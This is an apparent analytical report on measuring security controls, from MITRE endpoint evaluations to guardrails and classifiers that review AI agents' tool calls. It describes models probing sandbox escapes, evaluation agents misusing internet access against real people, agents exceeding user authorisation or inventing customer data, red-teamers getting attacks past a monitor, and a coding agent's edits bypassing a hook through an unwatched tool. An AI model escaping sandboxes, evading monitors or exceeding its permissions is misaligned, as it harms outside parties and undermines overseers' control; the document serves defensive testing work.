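A good reason to use the model under test is that a weaker model might miss a flaw that the stronger one would find an hour into the real exercise. Anthropic similarly has pre-release models try to escape from the software that isolates its test machines, so that staff can fix any flaws the models find. It has not published how many flaws this has uncovered, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the practice works.

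The supervisors should also check the model's report. If the model reports an escape, they should confirm from outside that it reached something beyond the inner sandbox. If it reports finding no way out, they should look at what it tried, since it may have given up early or declined the task.

### How much realism to pay for

Realistic tests can affect people outside them. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after a July incident in which agents used their internet access against real people and organisations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

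AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could achieve, which is hard to measure in an isolated environment. Testing whether a company's proxy blocks unlisted hosts is much easier. As in a canary test, only the company's own set-up needs to be realistic, and the target can be a simple server that the company owns.

For most companies, it therefore makes sense to start with fixed calls and short sequences. They are cheap enough to repeat, and the worst outcome is that a fake file reaches the company's own server. A live model is worth the extra expense and supervision where an undiscovered route could do serious harm. If the model finds one, the tester can save the tool calls it used and replay them after the repair, rather than relying on the model to find the same route again.

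## What public tests of endpoint security products measure

A company that replays calls against its own controls learns how they behave, but not whether another product would have done better. Public testers run the same attack against many vendors' products and publish the results. They have well-established programmes for endpoint security products, where they too have had to distinguish detecting an action from blocking it.

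An endpoint is a computer on a company's network, such as a laptop or a server. An endpoint security product runs on that computer, records what programs do, and can raise an alert or stop a program that looks malicious. Many are sold as "endpoint detection and response" (EDR). The machine where the coding agent works may well run one, and it could notice the command that uploads the file. But its maker built it to recognise attacks, not to enforce one company's list of permitted hosts.

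### How MITRE came to test blocking separately

MITRE has run its ATT&CK Evaluations since 2018. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's staff emulate an attacker on a network they built, with the vendor's product installed. Vendors take part voluntarily and pay for the evaluation. MITRE publishes the results but does not rank the products.

The first two rounds of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, with 12 and 21 products, measured only detection. Vendors sometimes remarked that their product would have prevented a particular step, but nobody could check. In 2020, MITRE Engenuity, the foundation that then ran the evaluations, announced an optional protection test for the third round to determine whether such claims were true. Many vendors skipped it, according to Microsoft, which took part. Since 2024, vendors have entered both the detection and protection tests unless they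 opt out, according to WithSecure.

In the detection scenarios, the vendor sets the product not to block anything, so the attack runs from beginning to end. MITRE grades the evidence the product provides for each small step. AhnLab's *Achieving 100% Protections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 7* lists the grades for 2025. "None" means the evidence fell short of the criteria. "General" means the product detected the activity without explaining it, "Tactic" adds why the attacker did it, and "Technique" adds how.

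A detection scenario is therefore much like running AgentCore's policy engine in LOG_ONLY mode. A product could get a perfect score even if its blocking function did not work. The scenario can also understate a product's protection because, as ESET points out, the product would normally block many of the emulated threats when it first encountered them.

Vendors turn blocking on for the protection tests. MITRE marks each test as blocked or not, and Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) explains that the testers also record how far the attack got before the product stopped it. According to AhnLab's account of the 2025 rules, a product passes if it stops the attack at a critical point, before the attacker has an impact, so it can pass even if some earlier steps succeeded.

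### The 2024 round

Nineteen vendors took part in 2024, according to MITRE (2024). The testers emulated North Korean malware for macOS and two kinds of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment.

The detection scenarios ran first, and vendors then had a day to reconfigure their products before the protection tests. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* notes that the protection tests used malicious activities the vendors had not seen before. The results are therefore better evidence than a repeat of the same attack would have been, but they describe products that vendors had just had a chance to adjust.

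The protection tests were micro-emulations that covered stealing files, encrypting files and spreading to other machines. Test 1 was the closest to the forbidden upload because it used rclone, an ordinary program for copying files to remote storage. Forrester notes that the tests left out restrictions a company might place on user accounts, and the tuning that happens as a product adapts to its users' normal behavior. A company with tight account permissions might therefore stop attacks that a product missed in the test.

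Trend Micro's *MITRE ATT&CK 2024 Results for Enterprise Security* reports that the company stopped 70% of the attacks and failed to block three, although it had regarded 100% as a foregone conclusion in earlier rounds. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop that vendors struggled to protect against attackers who were already inside. Ransomware can look like ordinary file encryption, so a product that blocks too readily will also interfere with normal work.

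To measure that interference, MITRE mixed harmless activity into the round. Palo Alto Networks counted 20 such checks in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase. Booth said that some vendors detected 100% of the malicious activity but also had a false-positive rate of 90%. Without the harmless activity, the test would have shown only their perfect detection rate. An alert from such a product is almost useless to an analyst, because harmless activity triggers it nearly as often as an attack does.

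### The 2025 round

Participation fell to 11 vendors in 2025. MITRE (2025) describes two scenarios. One is based on Scattered Spider, a criminal group that is good at tricking staff and abusing cloud accounts, and the other is based on Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. The round focused more on protection, meaning a product's ability to block attackers and contain threats in real time.

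Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* counts seven protection tests, and MITRE's *Scattered Spider Emulation Plans* also numbers them up to seven, but only five produced results about blocking attacks.

| Test | Subject | Use in the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stealing credentials | Attack |
| 2 | Tampering with the service that verifies users' identities | Dropped for all vendors |
| 3 | Moving from an unmanaged device to a managed one | Attack |
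| 4 | Running malware to gain access | Attack |
| 5 | Running malware and spreading to other machines | Attack |
| 6 | Ordinary work only | False positives |
| 7 | Taking over an Amazon cloud account | Attack |

A score of "100% protection" in this round thus rests on at most five attacks. One failure would have reduced it to 80%.

MITRE dropped Test 2 because it was too hard to tell the attacker's changes from legitimate administration. A company testing its own agent can avoid this problem by testing a written rule, such as the list of permitted hosts, because the tester then doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

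In Test 6, a tester played an employee doing routine work. MITRE's *Protections Test 6 Scenario (NOISE ONLY)* gives the full script. The employee schedules a daily backup, writes a note, looks up Windows services in a browser, checks the network configuration, connects to another machine, and uses curl to download a to-do list program, which they then install. MITRE marks all nine activities in its summary table as benign. Seven of them still have ATT&CK technique numbers, because attackers also schedule tasks and download programs, so a product that blocked every listed technique would have failed the test.

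According to Forrester, three products, from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked some of this harmless work. Blocking it is worse than raising an alert, because a block could leave the company without a backup when it needs one, while an unnecessary alert takes an analyst a few minutes. Vendors' charts of this test don't always distinguish blocks from alerts. CrowdStrike (2025), for example, labels the outcomes "Reported" and "Not reported", which describe alerts.

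The attack results show that detection and blocking scores can differ widely. ESET scored 66.67% for detection but 100% for protection, and says the protection score tied it for first among the nine vendors in the protection tests. A buyer who looked only at detection scores would have ranked it well below competitors that advertised 100%. ESET argues that labelling every step of an attack does little for security and can overwhelm analysts with alerts. It has an interest in making that argument, but its protection result supports at least part of it.

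AhnLab also reports 100% protection, and describes how its product stopped two of the attacks. In Test 1, the product recognised a downloaded program, Snaffler.exe, as a known malicious file, and in Test 5 it recognised a downloaded script in the same way. Both count as blocks, but neither shows whether the product would have stopped the attacker from searching the company's file shares with an unknown program. Similarly, an alert on a published atomic test doesn't show whether the product would detect the same technique carried out with an unknown program.

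CrowdStrike's account of the cloud test shows why it matters when a block happens. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, created a role with administrative privileges and launched a virtual machine with that role. CrowdStrike's product recognised the sequence within seconds, cut off the credentials and shut the machine down, which probably prevented much worse. But the attacker had already taken several forbidden actions, and a company with a rule against creating administrative roles should count the role's creation as a failure of that rule.

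### How a result becomes "100%"

Sophos announced "100% detection" across 16 attack steps and 90 sub-steps in the 2025 round. According to a footnote, this result came from the "Configuration Change" run, in which vendors could alter their products after the first run and try the attack again. Sophos had already seen the attack by then, so the figure doesn't show what its product would have detected the first time.

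The announcement also covers only detection, with blocking turned off, and omits Test 6, in which Sophos's product blocked harmless work. These limits don't make the headline false, but readers need to know which run it comes from and which tests it excludes.

Vendors disagree about how much a second run should count. Palo Alto Networks argues that a security team can't ask an attacker to repeat a step, so buyers should treat second-run results as information only, not as a measure of effectiveness. ESET defends the option of a second run, arguing that security teams reconfigure their products all the time and that a product is worth more if it is easy to adjust. Both points are reasonable and support publishing both results, since the first run is closer to how the product would handle an unfamiliar attack and the second to what a skilled team could do with it afterwards.

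Some vendor claims cover only part of an evaluation round. WatchGuard advertises "100% prevention" in a post that presents its results through the Windows scenario and leaves out the Linux and cloud parts of the other scenario. Cybereason describes its false positives as minimal, but Forrester lists it among the three vendors that blocked harmless activity. The two statements may refer to different parts of the evaluation, but a buyer who read only Cybereason's account would not know that its product had blocked harmless activity.

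Vendors can describe even a score below 100% too generously. AhnLab reports about 90% accuracy on the harmless steps in the detection scenarios, but says its products raised no threat alerts for normal activities. An accuracy of 90% means they raised alerts for roughly one harmless step in ten.

Forrester warns that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only its favourable results or turned on settings that no real company would use. The products tested can also differ more than their names suggest. In 2025, Trend Micro entered a combination of endpoint, network and cloud modules, so a customer who has bought only its endpoint module can't expect the same result. Cyberani entered several tools as part of a managed service.

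All these readings are possible because MITRE does not rank vendors. Many of the security staff Forrester talks to find the results hard to interpret, partly because MITRE has not said which outcomes indicate better performance. But the detailed results are public, so anyone with enough time can check a vendor's claim against them.

### How AV-Comparatives scores products

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, divides the same questions among several tests. Its *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* (2026) covers detection. It puts each product through a 14-step attack and records "active response" and "telemetry" separately for each step. Telemetry is recorded activity that an analyst could search later. The laboratory then runs five scenarios of harmless administrative work to see whether the product raises misleading alerts.

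| Product | Steps with an active response | Steps with telemetry | Harmless scenarios handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 4 of 5 |
| G Data | 5 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 5 of 5 |

Bitdefender's product raised more alerts about the attack and did slightly worse on the harmless scenarios. One miss in five scenarios is weak evidence of a general problem.

In this test, AV-Comparatives uses "active response" for steps that led to an immediate alert, as opposed to steps that only left records. Bitdefender's 11 active responses therefore do not mean that it blocked 11 steps. A company using this format for its agents should add a third column showing whether the action took effect.

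AV-Comparatives has a separate test for prevention and response. Its reports, such as the one on ESET's product (AV-Comparatives, 2025), list the product's response to each tested scenario. *Toughest Test Yet* (AV-Comparatives, 2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed in 2026. A pass mark is easier for a buyer to use than MITRE's tables, but it gives less detail about which attacks got through.

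Unlike MITRE, AV-Comparatives names only the products it certified in its detection test, nine in 2026, and gives the others private feedback. Vendors are probably more willing to enter a test when a failure stays private. But buyers can't tell a product that failed from one that never took part, and the published results look better than the full set would.

### MITRE's programme in 2026 and PIVOT

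MITRE publishes every participant's results, and vendors have become less willing to take part. Its enterprise evaluation had 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round.

Fewer vendors are entering MITRE's tests, which makes the results less useful for comparing products. For example, a buyer choosing between Microsoft's product and CrowdStrike's can't compare them using a round that CrowdStrike entered but Microsoft didn't. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told *Infosecurity* that the team tries to make each test harder than the last and sometimes doesn't "get the balance quite right." Forrester attributes the decline to some vendors putting their own product work first.

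MITRE has since changed how it consults outsiders. For the 2026 round, Trifiletti describes plans for forums and advisory councils where vendors and users can help shape the exercises, objectives and metrics. In February, MITRE (2026) also announced an independent advisory council for the wider ATT&CK programme. According to MITRE's *ATT&CK Advisory Council*, the council advises on subjects that include methodology and quality standards, but because it only advises, it can't bring vendors back by itself. In May, Field Effect (2026), which monitors customers' networks for attacks, announced that it would take part in the 2026 round, its second.

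SE Labs, a British testing company, has started a rival programme called PIVOT. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined. All five have taken part in MITRE's evaluations, but only CrowdStrike and Sophos entered the 2025 round. SE Labs began attacking the products in July 2026. Testing is due to end in October, and results are expected in January 2027.

PIVOT's scoring is close to what a test of agent controls needs. The testers follow each attack from start to finish and distinguish between products that identified malicious activity, products that interrupted the attack before it could do significant harm, and products that, like a log-only control, detected something but still let the attacker gain more privileges or move on.

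Analysts from the research firms Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication, which could catch errors and discourage selective reporting. SE Labs also shows vendors the gaps it finds before it publishes the results. This helps vendors improve their products, but it also means that a published failure may already have been fixed. It will not be clear how well the programme works until the results are published.

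### What a test of agent controls can borrow

The most useful practice to copy from these tests is keeping the scores separate. For each forbidden action, the company should record whether the control detected it, whether it stopped it, and which earlier actions had already succeeded. In the three-step plan to steal credentials, blocking the upload keeps the credentials from leaving, but the company should still record that the agent read a file outside the repository.

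The company should also keep the result of the first run. If the upload gets through, someone will correct the rule and try again, and the second result will look much better. The report should give both results and the configuration used each time, including the control's version, its mode and the kind of session. Otherwise, a "blocked" result in the company's own records could have a qualification that is easy to miss, as Sophos's 100% does.

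MITRE's script for Test 6 is a good model for harmless activity because it uses the same techniques as an attack. The coding agent's equivalent might be to download a package from the permitted registry, compress the output of a build and send it to the company's code server. Unlike correcting a spelling mistake, these actions resemble file theft closely enough to reveal a control that blocks too much.

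Independent testing is harder to copy inside a company. In Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*, Lex Crumpton, technical lead for MITRE's evaluations, explains that MITRE publishes a list of techniques that may come up, but vendors don't know which ones it will choose. A company could do a smaller version of this by having someone who didn't write the rules choose the test actions and vary them. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* describes carrying out the same technique by several methods, which makes it harder for a product to pass by recognising one command.

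MITRE's use of unmanaged devices is also worth copying. Its 2025 test included computers with no security product installed, such as an employee's own laptop, and Forrester reports that these were a blind spot for many vendors. A company could do the same for agents by running a session in a client that its policy does not cover.

In MITRE's endpoint tests, the testers follow a script, so each product faces nearly the same attack. An AI agent given the same task twice may choose different tools, so one product could look better than another only because the agent happened to try actions that were easier to block. Replaying fixed tool calls removes this variation.

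A public result also can't cover a company's own rules. An endpoint product ships with its maker's judgement of what is malicious, which is much the same for every customer. A company's list of permitted hosts exists only in its own configuration, and no outside laboratory has tested whether that list loaded.

Configuration matters for endpoint products as well. In August 2026, Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) reported on more than 338 million simulated attacks. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, adds that defences are improving overall, but gaps in detection and ransomware prevention remain. Picus sells attack simulations, and its tests differ from MITRE's, so the 37% is not directly comparable with a vendor's 100%. Still, the low figure is a good reason not to assume a product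 will do as well in a customer's network as it did in a test its maker prepared for.

### Independent tests of guardrails

Independent testing of guardrails for AI systems is much less developed. In March 2026, the American testing company NSS Labs announced what it described as one of the first independent programmes for testing such products, with the test-equipment maker Keysight as lead partner (NSS Labs, 2026). It also published a white paper arguing that many companies' AI systems fail basic adversarial tests of their guardrails. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the paper. AWS and Microsoft sell guardrails, so a buyer may want to know how much influence supporters have over the tests.

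NSS Labs released its test method on 28 April. It applies to products that work outside the model, which makes it more relevant to agent controls than a test of what a model will say. According to NSS Labs (2026), the method has eight parts:

- resistance to prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hostile instructions
- prevention of data theft
- resilience of the system
- accuracy in enforcing policies
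- security of agents and their tool calls
- quality of the records for auditors
- speed and capacity
- use with different models

The testers run hundreds of thousands of attack variations, and vendors don't see all the test cases in advance. That should make it harder to tune a product for the test.

Several parts are directly relevant to the forbidden upload. The tests of tool calls could show whether a guardrail stops a call that breaks a policy, and the policy tests could show whether it also stops legitimate calls. NSS Labs also includes performance under stress and adverse conditions, when a guardrail that fails open might let calls through. But the tests need to check what the tool did as well as what the guardrail decided.

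NSS Labs tests each product only on the features its maker has publicly documented. This is fair to a vendor that never claimed to control tool calls, but it means two products can both score well on different tests. A buyer has to check which features each test covered before comparing the scores.

The April release invited comments on the method and contained no product results. Some guardrail vendors have published comparisons of their own products with competitors' that list each prompt as "blocked" or "allowed". Those labels show how a guardrail classified the text. They can help a company decide which guardrails to try, but to find out whether one stops the upload, the company has to connect it to its own gateway, switch it to enforcement and send the file.

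## Block rates, false blocks and coverage

After a company has sent the forbidden upload through its own controls many times and in many forms, it can summarize the results mainly with the block rate, the false-block rate and coverage. All three are fractions, and people usually misread them because they have the wrong denominator in mind.

### Three fractions and their denominators

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
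|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Forbidden attempts that a control stopped | All forbidden attempts |
| False-block rate | Legitimate actions that a control stopped | All legitimate actions attempted |
| Coverage | Items on a stated list that someone has tested | All items on that list |

Refusals by the model don't count as forbidden attempts, and neither do calls that would have failed anyway, such as uploads to dead hosts.

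Published definitions of a block rate can be stricter or looser. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a control for tool calls, counts an attack as blocked only if the control stops it at or before the harmful action. In one experiment, though, the rates exclude runs in which the tested parts of the control reached no decision. The paper reports the share of undecided runs separately, which readers need because a control that decided only the easy cases could have a high block rate.

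In an example with invented numbers, a company makes 100 forbidden uploads to its own unlisted servers and 400 legitimate uploads to listed ones. The control detects 95 of the forbidden uploads and writes a "deny" entry for each, but stops only 60. The other 35 pass through a gateway that someone left in log-only mode. The control also stops 8 legitimate uploads and writes a "deny" entry for each.

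| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| Block rate | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| False-block rate | 8 of 400 | 2% |

A dashboard that counts "deny" entries would show 103 blocked threats. Of these, 60 are real blocks, 35 are files that reached the forbidden server, and 8 are ordinary work. A manager who reads the 95% detection rate as a block rate will think that 5 files got out, when 40 did. Finding the true number requires the receiving servers' records.

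Even a 2% false-block rate can make most blocks false, because legitimate actions far outnumber forbidden ones in ordinary work. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 legitimate uploads and 10 forbidden ones in a month. At the same rates of 2% and 60%, the control stops 200 legitimate uploads and 6 forbidden ones, so about 97% of its blocks are false. A developer who sees only the blocks will conclude that the control is broken, and may ask someone to turn it off.

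### One control can have several block rates

A block rate depends on both the control and the set of attempts used to test it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews tool calls in place of a person, shows how much the attempts matter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for two sets of dangerous actions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results for two more sets.

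| Forbidden attempts | Number | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% |
| Dangerous commands shown to people in a study of manual approval | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, designed to get past the classifier | Not given | 7%, after improvements |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |

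Anthropic changed the classifier over this period, which may explain part of the spread. The real cases are also harder. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", though with only 52 cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

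Anthropic's two-stage control had a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. The fast first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of real dangerous ones. The slower second stage re-examines whatever the first flags. It releases most of the false alarms but also some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate to 17%. A vendor can improve either rate by letting the other get worse, so a buyer should ask for both.

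It also matters whether a rate counts calls or whole sessions. If each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of a false block and the blocks are independent, a session of 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one. In Anthropic's auto mode this is usually tolerable, because the agent is told of the denial and typically needs only one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool asks a person.

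*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports block rates both by call and by conversation, and a report could accurately use either. In its simulated shop, where hostile customers try to talk an agent into breaking the rules, one guard blocked 57.5% of the calls by Mistral Large 3 that would have changed data, but it blocked something in only 30.1% of the conversations.

Another choice is whether to count attacks that the agent ignored. The detector in *AgentShield* (2026) relies partly on fake tools that no legitimate task needs. It raised an alarm on 26% to 37% of all attacks, but on the commercial models it caught 91% to 100% of the attacks that succeeded. The ranges differ because in most of the attacks that raised no alarm, the agent never did what the attacker wanted. The higher range is closer to what an operator needs to know, although it is still a detection rate rather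 than a block rate.

People who approve actions also have a block rate. In its study of manual approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, an operator who tests human approval with the first prompt of the day will probably overestimate the block rate.

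### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the company attempts 59 forbidden uploads and the control blocks all of them. The block rate is 100%, but the control might still fail occasionally. The more attempts it blocks without a failure, the lower its true failure rate is likely to be.

If each attempt gets through with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that none of n attempts gets through is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper bound, the tester finds the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

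(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but small n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all stopped | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound means that 59 blocks in a row would be unlikely if the control let through more than 5% of such attempts. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero.

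The same formula applies to false blocks. In its default setting, the control described in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions typical of software development. That result is consistent with a false-block rate of up to 5.8%, which would be very disruptive for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day. In its strictest setting, the control blocked 18 of the 50.

Some papers publish the upper bound next to the zero, which is good practice. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests a reviewer that can release calls another control has flagged. In one set-up, the reviewer wrongly released none of 242 harmful calls, and the paper gives an upper bound of 1.6%. The formula above gives 1.2%. The published figure is higher because it matches the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both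 directions.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and representative of those the control will face. Sending the same file to the same host 300 times meets neither condition. A proxy that compares a hostname with a list will return the same result every time, so the 300 attempts provide little more evidence than one. To learn more, the tester has to vary the host, tool, client and kind of session.

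Even a large, carefully run evaluation can leave the attack success rate uncertain. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to attack Claude Code in auto mode with instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. But the company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent results and the bound would be 4.1%. The right bound is probably between the two.

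The zero is also weak evidence about the classifier. With permission checks off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success even without a classifier. The result is reassuring about Claude Code as a whole, but it comes almost entirely from the models' own resistance to the attacks.

The assumption that test attempts are representative fails when an attacker searches for gaps. If a control has a hole that one in a thousand randomly chosen attempts would hit, a tester who makes 300 such attempts has a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds the hole will use it every time, so for that attacker the control's failure rate is close to 100%, whatever bound the tester calculated. Apollo Research's attackers looked for gaps in auto mode, and the classifier missed 12% of their attacks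 before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. The bound is therefore most useful for accidents, such as an agent that follows a stray upload link, and only if the test attempts resemble those accidents.

### Coverage of what?

A company that has 20 rules and tests only one can report a 100% block rate without knowing whether the other 19 block anything. Coverage, the share of rules tested, is meant to reveal this gap, but it depends entirely on the list of rules used to calculate it.

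| List | What 100% means | What may remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Someone has tried to break every written rule | The same action through another tool, and actions that no rule mentions |
| Techniques | Someone has tried at least one version of every listed technique | Other versions, and the company's own rules |
| Tools | Someone has tried a forbidden action with every tool the agent has | Other forbidden actions with the same tool, and tools added since |
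| Places | Someone has run tests in every client, operating system and kind of session | Places missing from the list |

None of these figures shows how many tests the controls passed. A company could have 100% coverage and a block rate of zero.

Lists of techniques make it easier to compare companies, but they vary in detail. ATT&CK has hundreds of entries, many of them specific enough to turn into a command. Most describe what human intruders do, so a company testing a coding agent should remove the irrelevant ones, explain why and say how many remain. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web security flaws, also lists ten risks for agents, but these are broad. The forbidden upload would count as tool misuse, but so would hundreds of other actions, and a company could claim full coverage after ten tests, one for each risk.

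Rule coverage has a different weakness, which software developer Markus Eisele came across in October 2026. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, he describes asking a coding agent to change one part of a small Java application. The agent was allowed to edit the source code and its tests, but not the application's configuration file. To enforce this, Eisele wrote a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call and can reject it.

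The agent made the requested change and the application's test passed, but Eisele found from the tool calls that neither edit had gone through the hook. Eisele had attached the hook to the "write_file" tool, and the agent had used "apply_diff", which changes a file by applying a patch. Both edits were permitted, so nothing went wrong, but the hook would not have stopped the agent from changing the configuration file in the same way.

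A canary test with "write_file" would probably have shown the rule working, and the company's rule coverage would have been 100%, but its tool coverage would have been much lower. The agent could change files with four built-in editing tools or through the shell, so the hook covered one route out of at least five. Eisele extended the hook to all four editing tools but left the shell uncovered for the experiment.

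The repair then caused a false block. The hook rejected an edit to a permitted Java file because it looked for the tool's arguments under the name given in the documentation and didn't find them. If Eisele had tested only forbidden edits, the hook would have appeared to work, because it was rejecting everything it couldn't read. Eisele also noticed that a link inside a permitted folder could lead to the configuration file, so the hook now checks where a path leads before deciding whether to allow the edit.

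Gaps in coverage between tools can also be deliberate. In auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because developers can review those changes in version control. The classifier's block rate therefore doesn't apply to those edits. A list of the agent's tools should mark these edits as not covered by the classifier, just as it should mark clients that a policy doesn't cover.

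The most informative coverage figure counts combinations of rule, tool and place where the agent runs. For example, a company with 4 rules, 5 tools and 3 places has 60 combinations. Testing each rule once, with one tool on one laptop, gives 100% rule coverage but covers only 4 of the 60 combinations, or 7%. The company can remove impossible combinations, such as uploading a file with a tool that only searches text, and then start with the ones in which a failure would do the most harm.

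### What blocking does to the work

A company can lose useful work when a control blocks an action. MITRE's test with harmless activity measures false blocks, which are one cause, but a correct block can also leave an agent unable to continue. The results of two studies of customer-service agents seem to conflict on how serious this is.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, over 2,970 runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow written rules. In the simplest design, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. In the most controlled design, a second copy of the model planned each step and a third, the verifier, checked each call against the rules. If the verifier rejected a call, the agent could revise it.

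The researchers counted a task as successful if the final database was correct, and as a safe success if the agent also broke no rules. The rule-checking verifier intercepted up to 94% of the calls that broke a rule, but in every setting that used it, fewer than 5% of tasks ended in safe success.

| Model and domain | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success without verifier | Safe success with verifier |
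|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was just as rare without the verifier, and in three of the four settings it was slightly higher with it. The table therefore doesn't support the summary by Dantas and colleagues that "Enforcement reduces SSR", meaning the safe success rate. Ordinary success hardly changed either. Across the runs with a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of those without any rejection or tool error and in 18.7% of those with only rejections, so a rejection did not usually make the task fail. The clearest drawback was extra computing, since the controlled designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

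A verifier stopped 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the retail domain but left almost no safe successes. The 94% and the safe success rate probably count different violations. When the researchers audited that model's retail runs, they found made-up or unsupported data, such as an invented customer name, in 93.7% of them. The 94% and 93.7% figures can hardly both be true of the same list of violations. The verifier's instructions also told it to approve any call that searches for a customer's identity, a step where an agent can use an invented name. In one run without the verifier, an agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it.

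The 94% also includes some rejections that didn't ultimately stop the agent. After three rejections in a row, the system let the agent's last proposal run so that the task could continue. An agent could therefore add three interceptions to the count and still carry out the forbidden action. This happened in only 28 runs, so it barely affects the results.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that blocking could raise task success. The tests used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which many tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. An agent could cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error and report success. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 78% of the observed failures were silent in this way.

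The researchers placed four simple programs, called gates, in front of the tools that change data. Each gate looks up the relevant record and applies one fixed rule, for example that a booking must be eligible for cancellation. If the call breaks the rule, the gate rejects it and gives the agent a reason. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 new runs in each condition. The improvement was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked a call, as one would expect if the gates caused it. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

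They also checked each rejected call against the benchmark's reference solution. If the solution made the same call, the block was false.

| What the gate checks | Blocks | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Whether the agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Whether a baggage change follows the rules | 42 | 2 | 40 |
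| Whether the number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Overall, 80% of the blocks were correct, but the baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time. The cancellation gate produced most of the benefit. An operator with several controls should therefore audit each one separately.

### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, partly because they measure success differently. Reddy and colleagues count a task as successful if it ends correctly. Sah and colleagues get their very low figures only when they also require that the agent broke no rule along the way. The stricter measure is useful because completion alone is a very poor indicator of safety. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of agents doing office work, 97% of unsafe runs still completed the task.

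A block can raise task success only if the forbidden action would have spoiled the result. Cancelling the wrong booking leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to succeed. But inventing a customer name may leave the final database correct, in which case blocking it doesn't raise task success. When Reddy and colleagues tried gates in a retail domain whose tools already refused many forbidden calls, successes fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar pattern with gates that a program generated from written policies. The gates cut violations sharply in both the retail and airline domains but significantly raised success only in the airline domain.

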